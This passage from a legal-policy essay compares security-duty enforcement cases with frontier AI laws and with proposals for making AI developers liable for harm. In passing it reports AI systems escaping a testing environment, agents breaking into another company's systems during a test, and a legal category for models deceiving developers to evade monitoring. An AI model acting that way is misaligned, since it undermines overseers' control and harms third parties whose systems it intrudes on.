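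Capita objected that the target was internal and that it had deliberately set it high to encourage staff to improve. No law or contract required it to respond within an hour, and it said the regulator was exceeding its remit. The ICO replied that it has to consider a company's organisational measures, including how the company applies them in practice.

I think Capita had a reasonable point about incentives.

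The ICO did not rely on Capita's one-hour target alone. It checked that one hour was normal among similar services, and Capita would have missed even the slowest of their targets by more than two days. Punishing companies for missing ambitious targets will lead them to set easier ones, but this objection would be stronger if a company had missed an unusually strict target by a few minutes. A frontier developer that publishes a safety framework may have the same incentive to promise less, because a regulator could hold it to its own promises where no outside standard is specific enough.

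Capita also held ISO 27001 accreditation. The ICO mentioned this only briefly, and used the standard to show where Capita had fallen short. The accreditation did not reduce the penalty. That seems right, because an ISO 27001 certificate mainly concerns how an organisation manages its security risks, and cannot show that someone will answer a particular alert on time. Relying on certificates can also encourage box-ticking.

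The ICO accepted that tiered accounts would be complex and potentially expensive to introduce across such a large network, but decided that Capita's size and the amount of data at risk justified the expense. It also noted that Capita had laid the foundations for tiering during its recovery from the attack and had since more than doubled its number of analysts. As in the Optus case, these later steps show that the measures were possible, but not that their cost would have seemed reasonable before the attack. The published notice gives no figure for the cost of tiering, so other companies cannot tell how much spending the ICO thinks is enough.

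### From £45 million to £14 million

In April 2025 the ICO proposed fines of £25 million for Capita plc and £20 million for the pensions subsidiary. Capita then accepted that it had broken the law but disputed the amount. The final calculation went as follows:

| Step | Capita plc | Pensions subsidiary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, based on seriousness and turnover | £38.7 million | £31.5 million | £70.2 million |
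| After mitigating and aggravating factors | £32.9 million | £25.2 million | £58.1 million |
| After a reduction to keep the fines proportionate | £11.5 million | £8.8 million | £20.3 million |
| After settlement | £8 million | £6 million | £14 million |

The ICO made the largest cut for proportionality. It was fining two companies in one group over essentially the same facts, and it took account of Capita's low profit margins, its admission of liability and the regulator's duty to consider economic growth. The ICO took off roughly another 30% under a settlement in which Capita agreed not to appeal.

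The ICO gave Capita some credit for what it did after the attack, such as offering credit monitoring to the people affected and working with other regulators. It had originally proposed a 10% reduction for mitigating factors but raised it to 20%, partly because Capita had admitted liability. This was one of three steps at which the admission helped Capita.

The ICO made these reductions without changing its findings on Capita's two main security failures. The final fine was about 0.6% of Capita's annual revenue, or roughly £2 for each person whose data the hackers stole. The ICO accepted that there was no evidence of significant actual harm, but it took into account the potential for fraud and distress.

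Capita got no credit for reporting the attack quickly. It notified the ICO about 14 hours after the ransomware appeared, well within the 72-hour legal limit. Capita argued that ignoring this would encourage companies to wait until the last moment. The ICO replied that the law already requires them to report without undue delay. In bribery cases, by contrast, prompt reporting is one of the main ways to earn a settlement, because companies generally have no duty to report.

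### A breach does not prove a failure

Under the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in case C-340/21, even a theft on this scale does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate.

The court held that a breach alone does not show that the measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires organisations to manage risk and does not assume that they can eliminate it. This avoids the problem with the word "adequate" in the Bribery Act.

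But the court also held that, in a claim for compensation, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. The controller is then in much the same position as Skansen at its trial.

The ruling came after the UK had left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, although they can take it into account. The wording it interprets is almost identical to the UK's.

At one point, the ICO came close to the reasoning that the EU court rejected. When Capita complained that the regulator had overlooked several technical controls, the ICO answered that the attacker had got round them. That would be a poor argument by itself, because an attacker can get round good controls too. But the rest of the ICO's case did not depend on the attack succeeding, because before the attack Capita had been missing its response target month after month and had left a known weakness open.

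### The Court of Appeal on proportionate steps

In February 2026, the Court of Appeal described the limits of the duty in similar terms in a case about the electronics retailer DSG. The barrister Peykova (2026), in *DSG Retail Limited v Information Commissioner [2026] EWCA Civ 140* quotes Lord Justice Warby as saying that the duty calls for "proportionate steps to guard against risk". A company does not have to guarantee that its security will hold.

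Hackers attacked DSG's payment systems in 2017 and 2018. The ICO (2026) says the attack affected the personal data of at least 14 million people. It fined DSG £500,000, the legal maximum at the time, and a tribunal halved the fine, according to the Upper Tribunal's *DSG Retail Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2024).

The appeal was about which data DSG had to protect. For most of the payment cards, the hackers obtained only the card number and expiry date. DSG argued that this was not personal data in the hackers' hands, because they could not identify the cardholders. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Its summary of the judgment, *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026), explains that a company must protect data about people the company itself can identify, whether or not a thief could. On DSG's view, companies would have had no duty to guard against ransomware attacks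 that harm people without the attacker needing to know who they are.

The court therefore did not decide whether DSG's security was good enough, and Warby's phrase gives no test for which steps are proportionate. The case also concerned the Data Protection Act 1998, which the current law has replaced. But Slaughter and May's *Identifiability in controllers' hands is key outcome of the DSG Retail appeal* argues that the same reasoning applies under the UK GDPR. Warby's description also fits Article 32, which requires security "appropriate to the risk".

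The court sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal about eight years after the attack. Security practice changes quickly, so the tribunal will have to be careful to judge DSG by what was reasonable in 2017 and 2018.

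## What frontier AI laws require of developers now

In the data protection cases, a court or regulator had to decide whether a company's security was good enough. American laws on frontier AI mostly don't require that judgment. California and New York require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, which describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks.

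In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which does not include that duty.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Developers with the main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Those that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation |
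| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | $1 million per violation |
| EU, AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Those with a model that poses "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
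| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | A bill that has not passed | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### The duty that California rejected

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm before releasing a model. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a human did it. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

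The bill covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", whoever was using it. Unlike the Bribery Act, the bill did not require a link between the offender and the company. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

Much of the rest of SB 1047 would be familiar to a British compliance officer. Before training began, the bill required a developer to have a written safety and security protocol, senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees followed it, and the ability to shut the model down. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance and describe how they had verified it. Abarca failed to do roughly this kind of verification with his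 supplier's letter.

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four things:

- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could still lose even if it had a good protocol or matched common practice in a careless industry.

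SB 1047 would have imposed a duty on developers rather than giving them a defence. The attorney general would have had to bring the case and, ordinarily, prove that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. The attorney general could have sought an injunction before anyone was hurt, but the large penalties would have applied only to violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

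### The argument over "reasonable care"

An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" about a model's safety. Opponents said this would require developers to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, and a group of Caltech researchers called such a guarantee virtually impossible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* replies that the bill expressly did not require "full certainty or practical certainty". It suggests the misreading probably helped persuade legislators to change the wording to "reasonable care".

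Supporters said the new wording was not unusual. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* argued that the few companies building extremely powerful models should have to take reasonable care to prevent very serious harm. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi called reasonable care the default standard in common law and said that nobody would have to "prove" anything. That fairly describes the burden in court, but a developer would still have had to explain its conduct every year in its compliance statement.

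American tort law already requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm to others, so victims could sue a careless developer after a disaster. On this view, SB 1047 would mainly have specified what developers must document and let the state act sooner.

This answers the claim about guarantees, but developers had a better objection, which also applies to the British guidance: they could not know in advance how much testing would be enough. Brookings accepts that it is difficult to discover everything a frontier model can do, and that the industry's best practices for this are still developing. The bill required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but little of either existed for catastrophic risks in 2024. I think this is a reason to publish better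 guidance rather than to have no standard.

In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These objections were not about the reasonable-care standard, so the veto does not show that such a standard is unworkable for AI.

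### SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States and describes SB 1047 as a stricter version. According to the official summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined.

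Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer uses national and international standards, which thresholds it sets for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks, and how it protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But SB 53 does not set the thresholds or the level of protection required. A developer can therefore comply fully by keeping modest promises, or break the law by falling slightly short of ambitious ones. Capita made a similar complaint about its one-hour target.

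Reasonableness plays a minor role in SB 53. The Act prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can therefore defend an inaccurate statement on those grounds, but the Act has no equivalent test for the decision to release a model.

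The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also kept risk assessments of models used only inside the company out of public view; developers send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. A $1 million fine is unlikely to worry a company that spends billions on training, but a public finding that it broke its safety promises might.

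SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. This narrow definition leaves out many of the near misses that a regulator would most want to know about. The one category that doesn't require injury is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

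### New York follows California

New York's legislature also started with a stricter bill. As passed in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her criticism is close to the developers' better objection to SB 1047.

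The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also removed the prohibition. A threshold of $500 million in revenue replaced those based on computing costs, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap on penalties at $1 million per violation. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk.

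New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also gave its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad powers to make and enforce rules. Those powers could be the most important difference from California, because a specialist regulator can add by rule some of the detail that Hochul thought was missing, and can update its rules without a new statute.

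### What following the EU's code proves

The EU's AI Act relies less on developers' own promises. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

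"Adequate" and "mitigate" are as open-ended as anything in SB 1047. The EU has tried to make them more concrete through a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A developer that signs this chapter agrees to write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it in Europe. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some less urgent harms. The deadline is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires developers to report such a breach even if nobody was injured.

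A developer may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. But the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so it is not a safe harbour. A developer that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing has practical advantages, because the Commission can assess a signatory mainly against the Code and must take the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine.

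The Act reserves a stronger effect for harmonised standards, which are detailed technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that complies with one is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers. This difference seems sensible, because experts wrote the code in under a year for a technology that changes every few months. The code is useful evidence of good practice, but treating it as proof would be risky.

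The UK has no equivalent law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Frontier developers in Britain must still follow general laws such as the UK GDPR, but the GDPR does not require them to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

### Texas and Colorado: defences tied to a standard

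Two American states have gone further than the EU's Code and written a recognised standard into a defence. Neither law is about catastrophic risk, but both show how a legislature might draft such a clause.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of intentional abuses, such as developing an AI system to incite people to harm themselves. A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. Discovery through an internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. The Act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise, which is the opposite of the burden Skansen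 faced.

Colorado's 2024 Act, as the law firm Alston & Bird describes it, addressed algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, such as software that unfairly rejects job applicants. In its original form, it required developers to use reasonable care and presumed that they had done so if they met the Act's specific requirements. A company also had a separate defence if it could prove that it had found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the Act's start to June 2026 and have kept revising it, so it is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to what Colorado requires.

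In both states, the defence requires a company to follow the standard and to find the problem itself. Colorado's original wording also requires the company to fix the problem. These conditions give companies a reason to look for problems, which Skansen's prosecution arguably did not.

The idea is harder to apply to a catastrophe. A company can correct a biased hiring tool, but finding out afterwards that a model has helped someone make a biological weapon would be of little use. NIST's framework is also a general method for managing risk, so a developer can follow it conscientiously without deciding how dangerous a model must be before it should not be released. A defence for frontier AI would need a more demanding standard, or at least one with thresholds.

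### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced.

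The bill looks unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and if it doesn't, its sponsors will have to start again. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what the party will do about AI.

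The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the Californian model. A large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. But a new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and an independent auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its own framework. Developers would also have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control, even if no one was hurt.

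A licensed independent verification organisation would also assess the biggest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. It would judge whether their precautions achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

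This is a real standard for precautions, but it differs from reasonable care. A court deciding whether a company was careless usually weighs the costs and benefits of a particular precaution, while the FRONTIER Act requires weighing those of the whole model. A model expected to bring enormous benefits could therefore pass even if its developer had skipped a cheap safeguard that would have made it much safer. A developer that had taken every available precaution could also fail if the remaining risk was too large, which is probably the right result for catastrophic risks.

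The bill does contain something very like a reasonable-steps defence, but it is for the verifiers. A verification organisation must lose its licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless it shows that it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer failed to make them. The Bribery Act has the same structure.

The government could also act before any harm occurred. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it.

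### Federal attempts to override state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Its summary cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the Act targets. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

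The bill would leave in place laws that apply to everyone, which should include ordinary negligence law. It might also leave in place a state law that made developers liable for releasing a model carelessly, since liability is not on the list of subjects the bill reserves for the federal government. Developers would probably argue that the bill overrides such a law.

In December 2025 President Trump, acting without Congress, ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The Justice Department set up a task force the next month solely to bring these challenges, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers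 have to comply with SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

### The White House Accord

The administration's policy relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month.

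The accord originally had no deadlines, but its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some in December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

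These are sensible steps, and several of them were missing in the enforcement cases. But they are easy to complete on paper. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish any work. The minimum standards are also internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against rules the company wrote.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents as it investigates possible violations of consumer protection law. A company that misleads customers about its precautions could be liable under that law even if no AI statute required the precautions. The accord could also become evidence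 of what careful developers do. If all six signatories have outside auditors by 2027, another frontier developer without one would have to explain why in a negligence case.

### When a developer rewrites its own rules

The main weakness of requiring a developer to follow its own framework is that the developer can change the framework. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need permission, and the justification does not have to satisfy a regulator. Changing the framework cannot excuse an earlier breach, but a developer that expects to breach a commitment can remove it beforehand.

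A developer's framework can change substantially. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe. Tests had also been less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. And a company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the old policy's strongest protections, especially against theft by governments. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise of regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals.

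The argument about competitors is serious, and Anthropic made the change openly. But it concerns what a company should do when its rivals are less careful, and a law can change what those rivals do. SB 53 does the opposite of what is needed by making a strict promise legally risky for the company that makes it, while requiring nothing comparable of a competitor that never made one.

Under SB 1047's reasonable-care standard, a court could have judged whether a developer's rewritten protocol was good enough, whether it was now worse than those of comparable developers, and whether the developer's reasons for the change were acceptable. Under SB 53, the attorney general can only compare the developer's conduct with the version in force at the time.

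Developers should be able to make some changes to their frameworks. They need to update old thresholds, as Ultra failed to do, and drop precautions that turn out not to work. They would also make fewer promises if they could never weaken one.

The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act are a better solution, because a developer could revise its framework freely as long as it still met requirements that somebody else had set. How much this helped would depend on what those requirements were. If they required only that a framework cover certain subjects, a developer could still weaken what it said about each of them. The annual audit would not catch this, because the auditor checks compliance with the framework as it stands. Only the verification organisations would have to assess whether the precautions were adequate, and only the very largest developers would have to hire one.

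## Proposals to make AI developers answer for harm unless they took precautions

SB 53 lets California fine developers for breaking their own frameworks or failing to report incidents, but it does not make them liable for harm their models cause. Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, proposes a crime that would make them liable in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), adapting the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud. He wrote the paper a month after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test.

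### Slabe's offence

The prosecution would have to prove that the conduct of an AI system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. It would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything. Deployment includes use inside the company, so a developer could be liable even for a model it had never released.

The company would then avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The precautions would have to be meant to stop the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

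Slabe's proposed offence links the company to its own system, so it could apply even when the person misusing a chatbot performs no services for the developer. It also requires harm rather than an underlying crime, so prosecutors would not have to show that an AI agent's behaviour meets the legal definition of hacking or fraud.

Slabe's article is an outline and gives no figure for the threshold. The offence seems not to cover a company that only runs another developer's model, since it did not develop the system. Slabe also shifts from "reasonable precautions" to "all reasonable care" when describing the defence, and the difference could decide a case. Halley held in the Australian Clinical Labs case that a company need not take every reasonable step, but a court might read "all reasonable care" more strictly.

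Slabe wants a criminal offence because damages only move money between two parties. A conviction condemns the company publicly, and a court could order it to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision. He expects few convictions but hopes the threat of "a trial of the safeguards" would change how developers behave. Such trials could be very rare, though, as they have been for bribery.

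He also argues that the idea has more precedent in American law than it seems to. The Supreme Court has twice let senior officers be convicted over their employees' conduct, in *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), while allowing a defence for an officer who was powerless to prevent it. Congress has made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure in 2024. These precedents give him only limited support, because the two Supreme Court cases concern individuals, as he acknowledges, and the bank offence requires prosecutors to prove wilfulness, which is much harder than proving harm.

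### Why existing crimes fit badly

American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. Since June 2026, section 250 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. The Act defines a senior manager as "an individual" with a significant role in running the organisation. Both rules require a human offender, and there may not be one if an AI agent breaks into a server and nobody at the company intended or expected it.

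Prosecutors in Florida are investigating whether OpenAI could be criminally liable for information its chatbot gave the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the state's attorney general said that if the bot were a person, it would face a murder charge.

The UK's failure-to-prevent offences look more promising because they do not require a guilty manager, but the case for treating an AI agent as an associated person looks weak. Section 199, as quoted in Dechert's *The UK’s New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025), applies when "a person who is associated with the body" commits fraud, and an AI system is not a legal person. The fraud offence does cover anyone who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation, and an AI agent that drafts a company's investor updates performs a service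 for it in the ordinary sense. But even if a court read "person" broadly enough to include an AI system, prosecutors would still have to prove that the system was dishonest and intended to benefit the company.

Lawyers advising companies look for a dishonest human instead. In an example from WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), a finance director approves an AI-drafted market announcement that describes a contract as signed, knowing it is unsigned and expecting to blame the software if anyone complains. WilmerHale thinks the AI system's role in the error would be largely irrelevant. A company can therefore be liable for the fraud offence when an employee uses an AI system as cover for dishonesty, but probably not when the system did something that nobody at the company wanted.

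The British offences are also limited to bribery, tax evasion and fraud. They would not cover damage to a power grid by a company's AI agent, even if the agent could be an associated person.

### Treating an AI system as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would change the existing rules rather than create a new offence. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he argues that liability requires an act, but the law assumes that only people act. He proposes treating what a company's algorithm does as something the company did. Companies answer for their employees because they control them and benefit from their work, and he argues that the same reasons apply to algorithms.

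In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. If the algorithm then causes criminal or civil harm, the company would be liable as if a human employee had caused it. Prosecutors could use this rule for any crime, without waiting for legislators to agree on a threshold of harm.

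Slabe calls this an elegant repair but has two main objections. First, most crimes require a state of mind, and an AI system has none. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, but a pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove, and a single disaster might not count as a pattern. Second, the quality of the company's precautions would not affect its guilt, because the rule treats the AI system's conduct as the company's own.

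The control test could also make the wrong party liable. A hospital that runs an AI agent on its own computers controls it day to day and benefits from it, but only the developer can retrain the model. Diamantis himself sees problems with rules of this type. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he sets out criteria for making one party answer for an algorithm's harm and concludes that most available liability models fail them, although he is optimistic about finding a better one.

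### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, would make developers pay for harm however careful they had been. According to Slabe, Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same legal class as keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes and injures someone, its owner pays for the injuries even if the cage was good.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It would apply this rule to harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, causes more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover the whole loss from any of them, and the developers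 would divide the cost afterwards. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers.

One reason for such a rule is that even careful developers will cause some disasters, and a reasonable-steps defence would leave the victims to bear the losses. Another is that the evidence is inside the developer's lab. As the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) puts it, "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Slabe's reversed burden of proof deals with the lack of evidence, but it would still leave the victims of careful developers without compensation.

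An economic argument also favours strict liability. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that companies tend to do too much of anything whose risks fall on other people. Under a reasonable-steps defence, a developer that has taken reasonable precautions can ignore the remaining risk when deciding whether to release a model, whereas under strict liability it has to take that risk into account.

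Slabe finds this persuasive for compensation but not for criminal law, because convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is meant to express. He also worries about deterring useful work. He writes that activities subject to strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste, usually have a narrow upside. That is less true of blasting, which the Future of Life Institute cites, since blasting makes room for roads and mines. But his worry has a sound economic basis. A developer collects only part of the benefit that its model brings to everyone else, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might hold back a model worth releasing.

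A legislature could adopt both rules. Victims of a catastrophe could then claim compensation from any developer whose model had caused it, but only a developer that failed to prove it had taken reasonable precautions would get a criminal record. The institute's bill would separate compensation from punishment less clearly, because a state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more for damage to infrastructure, even from a developer that had not been careless.

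Earlier recommendations from the Future of Life Institute (2024) included a compromise, with strict liability only for the most advanced systems and a rebuttable presumption of negligence for those a step below. Under that presumption, the developer would have to show that it had not been careless, which is close to a civil version of Slabe's defence.

### Negligence and safe harbours

Legislators could also leave liability to ordinary negligence law, under which a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. According to Lawfare, a website on law and security, courts often treat the breach of a relevant safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, and they give similar weight to industry standards and customs. The new transparency laws and voluntary commitments could therefore help victims even where they do not provide for compensation. Negligence law also applies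 to harms of any size and does not presume that a developer was at fault.

The main weakness of this approach is that a victim has to sue and then prove what happened inside the company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs are not transparent enough about their safety measures, tests and governance. Some victims will also have good commercial reasons not to sue. Slabe notes that Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which was rational for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry.

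Developers would prefer to know in advance whether their precautions are good enough, and a safe harbour could make that possible. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill's standard is much lower than reasonable care, because a developer that carelessly missed an obvious danger could keep its protection as long as it had not been reckless.

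A stricter safe harbour would protect a developer only after an approved outside auditor had examined its precautions. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has drafted a model law under which auditors would certify that a developer's safeguards were enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before it issued a permit to deploy the AI model. If certification also protected the developer from liability, specialists would judge the precautions before anyone was hurt, and the developer would have the certainty that the bribery guidance never gave British companies.

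But under a safe harbour, people harmed by a certified model would have no claim against its developer, even if the auditor had missed the danger. Auditors who compete for developers' business also have a reason to be lenient. Capita's security certificate did not excuse its failure to answer an alert, and an AI developer's certificate should probably count as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence.

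| Rule | What the other side must prove | Is a careful developer liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Slabe's offence | The developer's system caused harm above the threshold | No, if it proves its precautions were reasonable |
| Diamantis's rule | The company's algorithm did something that would make it liable if an employee had done it | Often yes, because precautions are not a general defence |
| Strict liability, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill | The model caused catastrophic harm | Yes |
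| Negligence | The developer was careless and this caused the harm | No |
| Safe harbour | The developer did not meet the conditions for protection | No, if it met them |

### The chatbot offences that the Lords passed

The UK Parliament has already debated a reasonable-steps defence for AI. On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted 203 to 148, against the government, to add a chatbot offence to a crime bill, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, had proposed the offence as part of a set of amendments.

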